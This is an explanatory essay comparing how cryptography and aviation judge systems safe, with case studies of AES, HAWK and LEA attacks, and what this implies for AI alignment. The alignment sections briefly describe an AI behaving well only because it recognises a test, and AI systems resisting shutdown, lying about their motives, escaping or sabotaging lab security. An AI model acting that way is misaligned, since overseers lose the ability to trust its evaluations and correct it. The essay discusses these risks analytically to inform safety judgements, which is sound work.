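# How cryptography, computer security and aviation judge a safety problem solved, and what carries over to AI alignment

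## What a field claims when it calls a system safe

Cryptography aims to keep information secret and authentic, the wider field of computer security aims to protect machines and data from deliberate misuse, and aviation safety aims to keep aircraft from crashing. Engineers in these fields regularly declare a system safe enough to rely on without a final proof. Banks encrypt payments with ciphers that nobody has proved secure, and passengers board aircraft whose makers accept that something could still go wrong. AI alignment is the property that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise unobserved. Alignment research has no settled practice for deciding when a system is safe enough to rely on. Researchers disagree about how close the problem is to a solution, and part of the disagreement is over what would count as one.

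In the older fields, "safe" or "solved" is a bounded claim. Written out in full, it has five parts:

- The system: exactly which design or product the claim covers.
- The property: what the system must do, or must never do.
- The environment: the conditions under which the property has to hold. If those conditions include an attacker, engineers write a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker knows, wants and can do.
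- The accepted level of failure: how often the system may fail, or how cheaply an attacker may break it, before it stops counting as safe. Whatever danger remains below that level is the residual risk.
- The evidence, with its date.

Practitioners rarely recite all five, because written standards supply most of them.

### The AES-128 cipher

A cipher is a procedure that uses a secret number, called the key, to make data unreadable and to make it readable again. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. The most widely used cipher is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected in an open competition in 2000. Web browsers, Wi-Fi, phone networks and bank cards all use it. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies three versions, including AES-128, which has a key of 128 binary digits.

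This claim covers only the written algorithm, not the programs that run it. A program that runs AES can leak the key through the time it takes to compute. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), written for NIST, cites an attack that recovers the key from a vulnerable program in minutes. Such an attack does not make the algorithm any weaker, but it can still expose users' data.

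NIST asked for a cipher whose output nobody could tell apart from a random reshuffling of all possible blocks of data. An attacker who learned the key could tell the difference at once, so a cipher with this property must also keep its key hidden.

The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the whole algorithm and can collect a great many matching inputs and outputs, often for inputs the attacker chooses. It also assumes a single key, drawn at random. A cipher judged safe under this model may no longer count as safe if the keys are chosen differently. For AES-256, the version with the longest key, Mouha lists an attack that needs about 2^99.5 operations, compared with 2^256 for trying every key, provided the attacker obtains data encrypted under several keys with a known mathematical relation. The attack does not apply to applications that always draw their keys at random.

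Trying every key always works in principle, so cryptographers can't claim that an attack on a cipher is impossible. They claim that it would take too much work. AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Cryptographers measure this work in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs, so 2^128 operations make 128 bits. The remaining risks include a lucky guess, which is negligible, and the discovery of a faster attack, which nobody can quantify.

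The evidence that a cipher is safe is the record of attempts to break it. In July 2021 the best attacks on the full AES-128 in Mouha's survey needed about 2^126 operations, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, and Mouha judged all three key lengths secure for the foreseeable future. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, described an improved attack on a weakened AES that runs fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with one of the company's models. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), it takes 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen inputs. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson saw no threat to AES and thought it perhaps more significant that the model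 had found nothing against the full cipher.

Then, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) reported a day later, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards. As a remedy, the companies endorse a faster move to post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Those standards replace methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages but leave AES in place, which suggests that AES is not affected. Still, nobody has publicly cleared AES-128 by name. Evidence of safety needs a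 date because people learned of these weaknesses without any change in the affected schemes between January and December.

### An airliner type

Aviation regulators approve a design, called a type, and then check that each aircraft conforms to it. The approval is a certification, a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or design meets a written standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains one accepted way to meet the standard for equipment on board large airliners.

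In aviation, the system is the equipment installed in one type of aircraft, considered separately and together. Other rules cover the airframe's strength and engine bursts. The property is freedom from catastrophic failure conditions, which the FAA defines as those that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The environment includes the approved range of flight, turbulence, icing, lightning and birds. It also includes the large assumption that the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain it by the approved procedures.

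Aviation states the failure rate it accepts. Each catastrophic failure condition must be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, which means on the order of one occurrence per billion flight hours or fewer. The evidence consists of analysis, tests, experience with comparable aircraft and engineering judgement. The FAA says a calculation that meets the number gives "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". One reason for caution is that the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. The analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the workload bearable, so the true residual risk includes human mistakes that the figure leaves out. The finding also applies only to one design at one time, and a manufacturer that modifies the aircraft has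 to assess the change.

### Accidents and adversaries

The accepted level of security for AES-128 is the amount of work needed to break it, while the accepted level of safety for an airliner is a failure rate. The measures differ because security concerns an adversary who adapts, and safety, in the narrow sense, concerns accidents. The FAA requires an analysis to consider external events such as gusts and bird strikes but expressly excludes sabotage. Separate industry standards cover the security of aircraft systems.

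Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and each fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both occur on the same flight about once in ten billion flights. But a saboteur who can reach both systems can disable both, so multiplying the failure rates no longer gives the chance of losing both. Similarly, if one message in 2^64 triggers a flaw in a program, that message will almost never occur by chance, but an attacker who knows of the flaw can send it every time. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and share what works, so a long period without incident may mean only that nobody has found a way in yet.

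AI systems can fail by accident or by acting as an adversary. A model may misread an instruction, much as a valve sticks. It may also behave well during a test because it recognises the test, which makes the system being tested the adversary. AES and airliners do not have this problem, because a cipher's attacker is separate from the cipher and a hydraulic pump cannot recognise an inspection and change its behaviour.

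### Carlsmith's definition of a solution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines a solution in terms of two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task.

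Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people achieve Safety and Benefits, build superintelligent agents (Creation), and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities (Elicitation). He counts only a loss of control as failure. If people never build such agents, they have avoided the problem, and if they build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics, they have handled it.

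This is a deliberately modest standard, and Carlsmith names five stricter ones that he does not adopt:

- Safety at all scales: people could go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build.
- Fully competitive safety: they could do so while keeping pace with extremely reckless rivals.
- Permanent safety: no loss of control ever happens later.
- Near-term safety: none happens in roughly the first few decades.
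- Complete alignment: the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

His main reason is that safe superintelligent helpers could work on the harder goals, and would do it better than people planning ahead today. But "solved" in this sense is a weaker claim than it sounds. One developer could solve the problem while another's rogue AI was already loose, and people could lose control soon afterwards.

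### The same five parts for an aligned AI system

The sentence "this AI system is aligned" is hard to fit into the form that works for AES-128 and for an airliner.

A claim that a system is safe depends on what counts as the system. A published document specifies AES-128 completely, but "this AI system" could mean a trained model, the model together with the monitoring and restrictions around it, or even the successors it helps to design. Carlsmith accepts any arrangement that elicits the AI's capabilities safely, whatever the AI's motives, so safety may depend partly on the restrictions. Finding a model safe under restrictions would then be little evidence that the same model is safe without them.

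Nearly everyone agrees that an aligned system does not resist shutdown, lie about its own motives or try to escape. Less flagrant cases are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a model whose written rules seem to imply that it should lie to a terrorist about its safety-relevant properties, in a situation the people who wrote the rules never considered, so it is unclear what they intended. He thinks preventing the flagrant cases goes a long way, and that seems right, but there is a deeper disagreement about what counts as a solution. A hostile superintelligence that did useful work under perfect guard could satisfy his definition. It would not be aligned in the ordinary sense, which concerns what the system pursues, and it would fall far short of complete alignment.

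The environment is harder still, because it depends on how much power people have already given the system. Carlsmith describes a range from a model confined to a secure laboratory to AI systems that run companies, courts and armies. Rogue behaviour gets easier as AI systems gain power. For example, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily. An airliner's certificate covers stated flight conditions, and nobody treats it as permission to fly outside them. But people would probably treat a laboratory finding that an AI is aligned as a reason to move it out of the laboratory.

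The accepted level of failure is the least defined part of a safety claim in alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the dispute among researchers, collects several estimates of the risk. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". These figures measure different outcomes, and all of them are guesses about how large the risk is, not proposals for how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes closest to naming an acceptable level when he argues that companies must make AI systems "millions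 of times safer" to match what society tolerates from nuclear reactors. Dividing 25% by a million gives about one in four million. Aviation uses the flight hour as its unit and cryptography uses the operation, but alignment has no agreed unit, so it is unclear whether that figure would apply per year, per model or once for all of history.

Evidence exists, but people use it to support different claims. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, argues that developers can fail many times, learn and recover, because progress has been smooth. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replies in effect that the work so far has been "on easy mode", since models are not yet really superhuman. Both could be right about the models they have seen. They disagree about whether that experience will hold for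 much stronger systems. Knowing when researchers gathered the evidence does not settle this, because the systems that matter most did not exist then.

### What the verdict would permit

These gaps matter because, in practice, a verdict of safety is a permission. Certification lets an airline carry passengers, and trust in AES lets a bank send payments over networks that strangers can tap. A verdict that AI is safe would let developers relax precautions such as confinement, monitoring and human approval of important actions, which are among the best ways to discover that the verdict was wrong. It would also let institutions hand AI systems more power. Some people understand alignment as making AI to which humanity could defer wholesale. A solution in Carlsmith's sense does not imply that people have handed over control, or that they should be comfortable doing so. He pictures humans who still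 try to understand their situation and use AI as help. But anyone who hears "alignment is solved" without his definition could easily take it as permission to defer to AI wholesale.

The evidence that engineers and AI developers offer for verdicts of this kind takes several forms:

- Cryptographers publish a cipher, let anyone attack it and count the years it survives; for AI models the counterpart is red teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail.
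- Designers leave a margin between what a system must withstand and what they expect it to meet.
- Mathematicians prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem they believe to be hard.
- Evaluators examine a product against a written standard and grade how thoroughly its makers developed and tested it.
- Programmers write proofs that software meets its specification, and a computer checks every step.
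- Aircraft manufacturers analyse how each part could fail and show a regulator that the consequences are tolerable or rare enough.
- Airlines and investigators record faults and accidents, and manufacturers repair the design.
- Statisticians work out from hours of failure-free operation how high the failure rate could still be.
- Developers assemble a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and outside reviewers look for its weak points.

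## How ciphers earn trust by surviving attack

Trust in AES rests on a record of failed attacks that began with a public competition NIST ran from 1997 to 2001. NIST has since used largely the same process for other cryptographic standards.

### The AES competition

NIST needed a new cipher because computers had become fast enough to break the old one. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) used a key of 56 binary digits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. NIST had no money to pay outsiders to design or attack a replacement, and it was not at all clear that they would do the work unpaid. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the project at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that the agency could offer designers only the honour of winning, and attackers only good subjects for papers and dissertations.

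NIST announced its plan in January 1997, held a workshop on the requirements in April and called for candidates in September. Each team had to submit a full specification, source code and its own analysis of how the cipher stood up to known attacks. By the June 1998 deadline, NIST had received 21 submissions, six of them incomplete. The teams behind the other 15 presented their ciphers at a conference that August, where audience members proposed attacks on the spot. NIST allowed no changes to the designs during the first round.

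Over the next eight months cryptographers sent in 28 papers and 56 sets of comments. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, list major attacks on five of the candidates:

- LOKI97: an attack that needs about 2^56 inputs with their matching outputs.
- MAGENTA: an attack that needs about 2^64 inputs of the attacker's choice, or 2^33 known inputs and 2^97 steps of analysis.
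- HPC: for 128-bit keys, one key in 256 has about a billion equivalents, meaning other keys that encrypt in exactly the same way.
- FROG: about one key in a billion is weak, and an attacker can find such a key with about 2^56 work.
- DEAL: a 192-bit key gives no more security than a 128-bit key.

NIST confirmed the attacks on LOKI97 and MAGENTA and the equivalent keys of HPC. Few of these attacks would have been practical, but they were serious enough to count against a cipher meant to last for decades. LOKI97 was vulnerable even though it came from a family of ciphers that dated back to 1989.

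NIST judged the candidates first on security, then on speed, memory use and flexibility, and in August 1999 named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. The second round brought 37 more papers and 136 sets of comments. In *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) knew of no attack on the full version of any finalist, only on simplified versions. They wrote that assessing the finalists' security was "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem".

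On 2 October 2000 NIST selected Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. All five finalists had survived attack, so the attacks eliminated weak candidates but did not determine the winner. Smid says a significant factor was Rijndael's consistently good performance in software, in hardware and on smart cards. NIST published the final standard on 26 November 2001.

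The competition produced a cipher, Rijndael, and a record of skilled people who had good reasons to break it and could not. NIST said it would keep following new attacks and reconsider the standard every five years.

### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack is evidence of security only if the attackers would probably have succeeded against a flawed cipher. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they tried, what they knew, whether they would have reported a break, and whether they were all attacking the same cipher.

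The effort spent attacking a cipher is easy to overestimate, because outsiders can see how many years it has been public but not how many hours people have spent trying to break it. In the first AES round, NIST received no comments on the security of some candidates, so those ciphers may have gone unbroken because nobody had tried. The 2001 report warns that in a short contest, ciphers that look simple or resemble older ones attract more attacks, so they can seem weaker than an unusual new design that few people have studied.

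Attackers also need the right knowledge. They can test a new cipher against every technique they know, but Smid notes that a promising design is often broken by an attack that nobody knew beforehand. A hundred failed attacks by specialists in one branch of mathematics are weak evidence against a flaw that only specialists in another branch would find.

Whether successful attackers disclose a break depends on their incentives. In the AES contest, a break made a good paper, and rival teams had an additional reason to publish one. But intelligence agencies also attack ciphers, and they may prefer to keep a break secret. NIST worried that the US National Security Agency (NSA) would report a classified weakness in a candidate, since NIST might then have to rate the cipher lower without saying why. The two agencies discussed the problem and found no good solution. According to Smid, the situation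 never arose.

Finally, the design has to stay fixed, because after any change, the earlier attacks were on a different cipher. At the last AES conference, representatives of the four other finalists all named Rijndael as their favourite apart from their own cipher, provided that it got more rounds of scrambling. More rounds would probably have made it stronger. NIST left all the designs unchanged, partly because nobody knew how extra rounds would affect the existing security analysis for some of them, and partly because much of the speed testing would have had to be redone.

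### How far survival should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on these conditions. Let *p* be the probability, before any review, that a cipher has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the chance that the review would find the flaw if there were one. If the review finds nothing, the probability that the cipher is flawed becomes

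*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

For an illustration, take *p* as one third, since cryptographers found major attacks on five of the 15 AES candidates in the first round.

| Chance that reviewers would find an existing flaw | Probability of a flaw after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The probability that an unbroken cipher is flawed stays near 33% if its reviewers were careless, but falls close to zero if they were excellent. In both cases, the public sees a cipher that nobody has broken.

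A second review helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. Suppose a cipher has a 33% chance of containing a flaw, and two teams each have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If their chances are independent, the probability of a flaw falls to 20% after the first team finds nothing and to 11% after the second team also finds nothing. If both teams use the same methods and would overlook the same flaws, the probability stays at 20% however long the second team works. The tenth year of similar attacks on a cipher may therefore add much less evidence of its security than the first.

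Nobody can measure *d* directly. The best clue is flaws that turn up late, because earlier reviewers had the chance to find them and didn't.

### Schemes that fell late

In 2016 NIST began a similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, and 69 submissions met its entry requirements. Two of them failed after years of review. Rainbow was a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether it has been altered. It was a finalist when the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 how to recover a key in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was broken a few months later. The attack, which Anthropic mentions in its account of HAWK, took about an hour on one computer. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru based it on a theorem in pure mathematics published in 1997, so in this case cryptographers had been missing knowledge from a neighbouring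 field.

Other candidates failed early, which is the purpose of the process. In 2022 NIST opened a further contest for signature schemes. Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced a practical forgery against the first-round candidate EHTv3 that took about 122 hours on a single processor core. In the second round, Le (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported an attack that lowered the security of eight of the 11 proposed versions of SNOVA. Because experts were finding real flaws in this contest's candidates, HAWK's survival looks like better evidence than it turned out to be.

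### HAWK

HAWK passed two rounds of that contest over two years, and NIST advanced it to the third in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the only one of the nine remaining candidates built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's private key is a transformation that disguises a very simple grid. Anyone who can work out that transformation from the public key can forge signatures.

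Researchers had already come close to breaking HAWK. Ludo Pulles, one of its designers, says in lecture slides that it "dodged two bullets", meaning published attacks on closely related problems that happened not to cover the version HAWK uses. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry, a way of mapping the grid onto itself, that broke one of the assumptions behind HAWK's security. The designers amended the assumption during the review to allow for it. A year later van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one further symmetry of the right kind could halve HAWK's bits of security, though nobody knew how to find one. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on the contest's mailing list, NIST warned that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions".

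A false alarm followed. On 25 June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published an attack that, if a few plausible conjectures held, would have broken HAWK in polynomial time, so even much larger keys would have given little protection. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk that August, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days implementing the attack with help from AI models. The crucial step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 trials at size 16. The real HAWK uses sizes of 512 and 1,024. Nelson and colleagues then acknowledged that they had miscounted a quantity the attack depended on.

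Anthropic published a real attack on HAWK on 28 July. One of its researchers had set several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview to work on the scheme, with access to the published literature and mathematical software. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

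Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. From the public key, the attacker computes a second grid with half as many dimensions as the original. One of the shortest steps between points in this new grid encodes a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had asked for. With that symmetry, the attacker can recover a working key from another grid that also has half as many dimensions as the original. Most of the computation goes into searching for short steps, and it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the bits of security.

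The estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a practice target, fell from 2^64 operations (2^62 in the technical paper) to 2^38. That is tens of millions of times less work, and Straznickas and Weis recovered real HAWK-256 keys in a few hours on one server. The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for use. For HAWK-512, the proven figure fell from 2^150 operations to at most 2^108, and a less rigorous estimate puts it near 2^81. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but small keys and speed were the main reasons to want HAWK.

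### Known tools and scarce attention

The attack needed little new mathematics, and Saarinen says the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. The method for finding short steps in a grid came from a 2023 paper, and the method for turning a symmetry into a key came from van Gent and Pulles. The main new idea was to use a symmetry of HAWK's number system other than complex conjugation, the most familiar one. Straznickas and Weis say that every earlier attack of this kind they know of used only complex conjugation.

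HAWK's survival showed only that no one had yet combined certain published results. If breaking it had required a new branch of mathematics, its survival would at least have shown that it resisted everything already in the literature. Very few people know this part of number theory well enough to attempt such an attack, and they have other research to do. Surviving "two years of expert review" therefore partly reflected how little time those people had, not just how secure HAWK was. This matters for every scheme that people trust because it has lasted.

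The human reviewers had all the ingredients for about a year, not two, because one of them appeared only in 2025. They may also have been close to finding the flaw. Saarinen's talk reproduces a message from Cong Ling, who co-authored the mistaken June attack, saying that his group had presented a related method in 2026 that might also have weakened HAWK, but that AI "outpaced" them. Perhaps human experts would have found the flaw before HAWK became a standard, but nobody relying on the review could have known that.

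Prize money doesn't always attract enough attention to expose a weakness. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, offered $10,000 for each of the harder puzzles in a series based on McEliece, an old family of encryption schemes. It graded the puzzles by how much work a crude search would take, and solvers had reached level 83 by the deadline. In 2026 Saarinen solved five puzzles between levels 129 and 252 with a method from AI experiments. The level-252 puzzle took about six minutes on a laptop. The puzzles use unusual settings, and the result doesn't threaten the standardised version of McEliece. Still, while the prize was on offer, they had looked far harder than they were.

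### What AI review adds to the record

Saarinen is hopeful because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there". A scheme's survival should count for more once AI models, as well as people, have searched it thoroughly and found nothing. In the earlier example, reviewers with a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw found none, which left a 20% probability that the cipher was flawed. If an AI review that would catch 80% of the flaws they missed also finds nothing, the probability drops to about 5%.

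The same reasoning lowers confidence in schemes that AI has not yet examined. Someone who believed that expert review catches 90% of flaws, and who lowers that estimate to 50% after HAWK, should raise the probability of a hidden flaw from 5% to 20%, even though they have learned nothing new about the scheme itself. One broken candidate is weak evidence for so large a revision, but the breaks of Rainbow and SIKE also support it, and Anthropic expects that many ciphers now in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

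How much we can learn from an AI's failure to find an attack depends on how hard it tried, just as with people. When Anthropic first pointed its model at weakened versions of AES, the model gave up and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". It found its improved attack only after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. In the work on HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the idea behind the eventual attack as infeasible before another copy made it work. Had Anthropic stopped early in either case, it could have truthfully announced that its model had found nothing, but this would have been very weak evidence that no better attack existed.

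In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) urges AI labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each system received. Cryptographers have seldom kept such a record of their own work, because failed attacks rarely lead to a paper. CIRG already gives failed attacks some weight. Anthropic found no better attack on lattice schemes without extra algebraic structure, and it also strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG counts the two results together as "meaningful evidence" that those schemes are secure.

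That request is more pressing since the labs' announcement of 5 December, which did not name the standards affected. Without a list of what the models attacked, outsiders cannot tell whether models have spent weeks failing to break a scheme, have never examined it, or have already broken it. The list would also need dates and the names of the models, because one model's failure to break a scheme is limited evidence that the next will fail. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers only a year before the HAWK attack.

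## Safety margins in ciphers and in aircraft structures

Cryptographers ask whether a cipher has survived attack and how close the attackers came to breaking it. They can measure how close they came because most ciphers repeat the same steps many times, so anyone can make a weaker version by leaving out some of the repetitions.

### How designers choose the number of rounds

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks by repeating a set of steps called a round. Nasr and Carlini describe these steps in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The cipher replaces each byte with the value listed for it in a fixed table, the S-box. It then moves the bytes around, blends them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. AES-128 uses ten rounds, since a single round gives almost no protection.

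The designers explain the choice of ten rounds in *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (1999). Attacks faster than trying every key were known for up to six rounds, so they added four more as a security margin. Two rounds make every bit of the data depend on every bit from before them, so four extra rounds amount to one complete mixing at each end of the cipher. The best attack on six rounds also relied on a pattern that ran through four of them, so breaking ten rounds the same way would require a pattern through eight.

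Rival designers thought Rijndael, which became AES, had too few rounds. In *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000) defined a cipher's safety factor as its total number of rounds divided by the largest number that anyone had broken. They wanted a factor of at least 2. Serpent scored 3.56, their own Twofish 2.67, MARS 1.90, RC6 1.18, and Rijndael with a 128-bit key 1.11. Rijndael's low score came from a nine-round attack that worked only against 256-bit keys and required data encrypted under related keys. Attacks on AES-128 reach seven rounds, which gives a factor of about 1.43.

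Schneier and colleagues acknowledged that their measure favours ciphers that few people have studied. It also depends heavily on what counts as a break. They counted any method faster than trying every key, which would now include the 2^126 attack on the full AES-128. That would give AES-128 a safety factor of 1, the score of a broken cipher, although nobody treats it as broken. NIST declined to reduce its judgement to one number. It rated Rijndael's margin adequate and the margins of MARS, Serpent and Twofish high, but chose Rijndael.

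### Seven rounds of AES-128

The July 2026 attack that Anthropic's model found belongs to a family that goes back to 2008. These attacks work because four rounds of AES scramble data less thoroughly than they should. If an attacker encrypts 256 inputs that differ in a single byte, only a tiny fraction of conceivable patterns can appear in a given byte of the outputs. The attacker lists the possible patterns in advance in an enormous table, then guesses the few bytes of key needed to strip away the outer rounds, works out the pattern in the middle and looks it up. If the pattern isn't in the table, the guess was wrong.

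By 2013, Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean had reduced the computation needed to attack seven rounds to 2^99 operations, using 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker and storage for 2^90 blocks. Nobody found an attack that needed fewer operations with that amount of data until 2026.

The older attack had to try all 256 values of one particular key byte before it could use the table. The new one avoids this guess by exploiting the algebra of the S-box, which replaces a byte with its reciprocal, in a special arithmetic of 256 numbers, and then applies a fixed and easily reversed scrambling. In this arithmetic, any number added to itself gives zero. For each input, the table supplies a value *d* and the attacker can compute a value *g* from the output. The two are related by

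*g* = *s*²/*d* + *s*,

where *s* is an unknown byte that stays the same for all the inputs. Adding two of these equations removes the *s* at the end:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ = *s*²(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂).

Dividing one such sum by another removes *s*² as well. The attacker can then compare the outputs with the table without knowing *s* or the key byte. The full attack uses this principle to build a fingerprint that also does not depend on the order of the inputs.

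Computing the fingerprint directly takes as much work as it saves, so the attack needs several further shortcuts. With them, Nasr and Carlini put the total at between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how they are counted. That is about 200 to 800 times less work than in 2013.

The full cipher remains unbroken, partly because it has three more rounds and the new technique does not extend easily. All the other unknown bytes in the attack pass through the step that mixes bytes in groups of four, which destroys the simple relation between *g* and *d*. The attack also needs as much data as before. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), just transmitting the 2^105 blocks at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

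Since nobody can run such an attack, the evidence that it works is indirect. Nasr and Carlini ran it in full on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On real seven-round AES, they recovered 50 keys out of 50 in a test that skipped the two parts too large to run. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also sped up the same 2013 attack, using a related property of the reciprocal. Their paper, *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, reached a preprint archive one day after Anthropic published. They note that the property's usefulness for attacks of this kind had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

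Published attacks on AES-128 still reach seven of its ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind their December findings, so outsiders cannot rule out an unpublished attack that reaches more.

### Thirteen rounds of LEA

An attack on a weakened cipher can also go from impossible to easy without changing the margin. LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, has 24 rounds. Anthropic reports that the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 work, and that its model found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Because the new attack is practical, Anthropic could check it by choosing a random key and recovering it.

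MDWiki's *LEA (cipher)* gives the margin as more than 37% of the rounds, which implies that known attacks reach at most 15 of the 24. The new result on 13 rounds therefore did not change the margin. It would have changed a margin based only on practical attacks, but that measure would ignore every theoretical attack until it became practical. Neither measure gives users much warning of how soon the next improvement will come. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken, though in July Anthropic was still working out how far its attack extends to 14 rounds.

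### The argument for smaller margins

Extra rounds take time and energy on every device that encrypts data. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) argues that several widely used algorithms have more rounds than the evidence warrants. Designers are right to start cautiously, since nobody wants a new cipher broken during a competition. On this view, though, nobody lowers the number later, when years of attacks have made little headway, because the people who could judge a lower number have no incentive to propose it. Aumasson suggests nine rounds for AES-128 and eight instead of 20 for ChaCha, a cipher that also protects web traffic. ChaCha would then run 2.5 times as fast.

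Part of the argument is that many published attacks are less practical than they look. Cryptanalysts usually count operations and give almost no weight to the memory an attack needs. But anyone who could build that much storage could instead build circuits that try keys. The 2013 attack on seven-round AES takes 2^99 operations and 2^90 blocks of storage. About 540 million circuits trying keys in parallel would finish in the same number of steps, with far less hardware. Aumasson adds that attackers have easier ways in, since the chance that a reader's device contains a remotely exploitable flaw is close to 1, and adding rounds to a cipher doesn't protect against such flaws.

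The standard reply is that attacks always get better and never get worse, an adage made popular by Bruce Schneier, who is named first on the Twofish comments. In 2009 Schneier called for AES-128 to have 16 rounds. Aumasson accepts that computing gets cheaper and that people refine known attacks, but observes that the big improvements come from new kinds of attack. In his account, attacks on modern ciphers tend to level off once people have tried the main techniques.

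Aumasson's follow-up, *6 years after too much crypto*, reports that every proposal had held up as of November 2025. However, attacks on ChaCha improved considerably in those six years. The best attack on six rounds fell from 2^127 operations to 2^57, and the best on seven rounds fell from 2^238 to 2^148, a reduction by a factor of 2^90. Both still need impossible amounts of data, and nobody has published an attack on eight rounds, but eight leaves a margin of only one round. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight too risky.

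The AES and LEA results came after that review. The seven-round attack on AES had levelled off for 13 years, even though known methods could have improved it. A long plateau is therefore weaker evidence that a margin is safe. The improved attack still reaches only seven rounds, so it does not show that ten are too few. The dispute also makes little practical difference for AES, since *6 years after too much crypto* concedes that removing one round brings no meaningful gain because modern processors already run AES so fast. When a margin slows a cipher that little, keeping it is the better choice.

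### Load and strength in aircraft

*Too Much Crypto explained*, a text that Aumasson drafted with an AI model and then edited, compares ciphers to highway bridges, which engineers build with a safety margin but not to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. The trade-off is sharper for aircraft designers, because every kilogram of unneeded structure increases the fuel burned on every flight.

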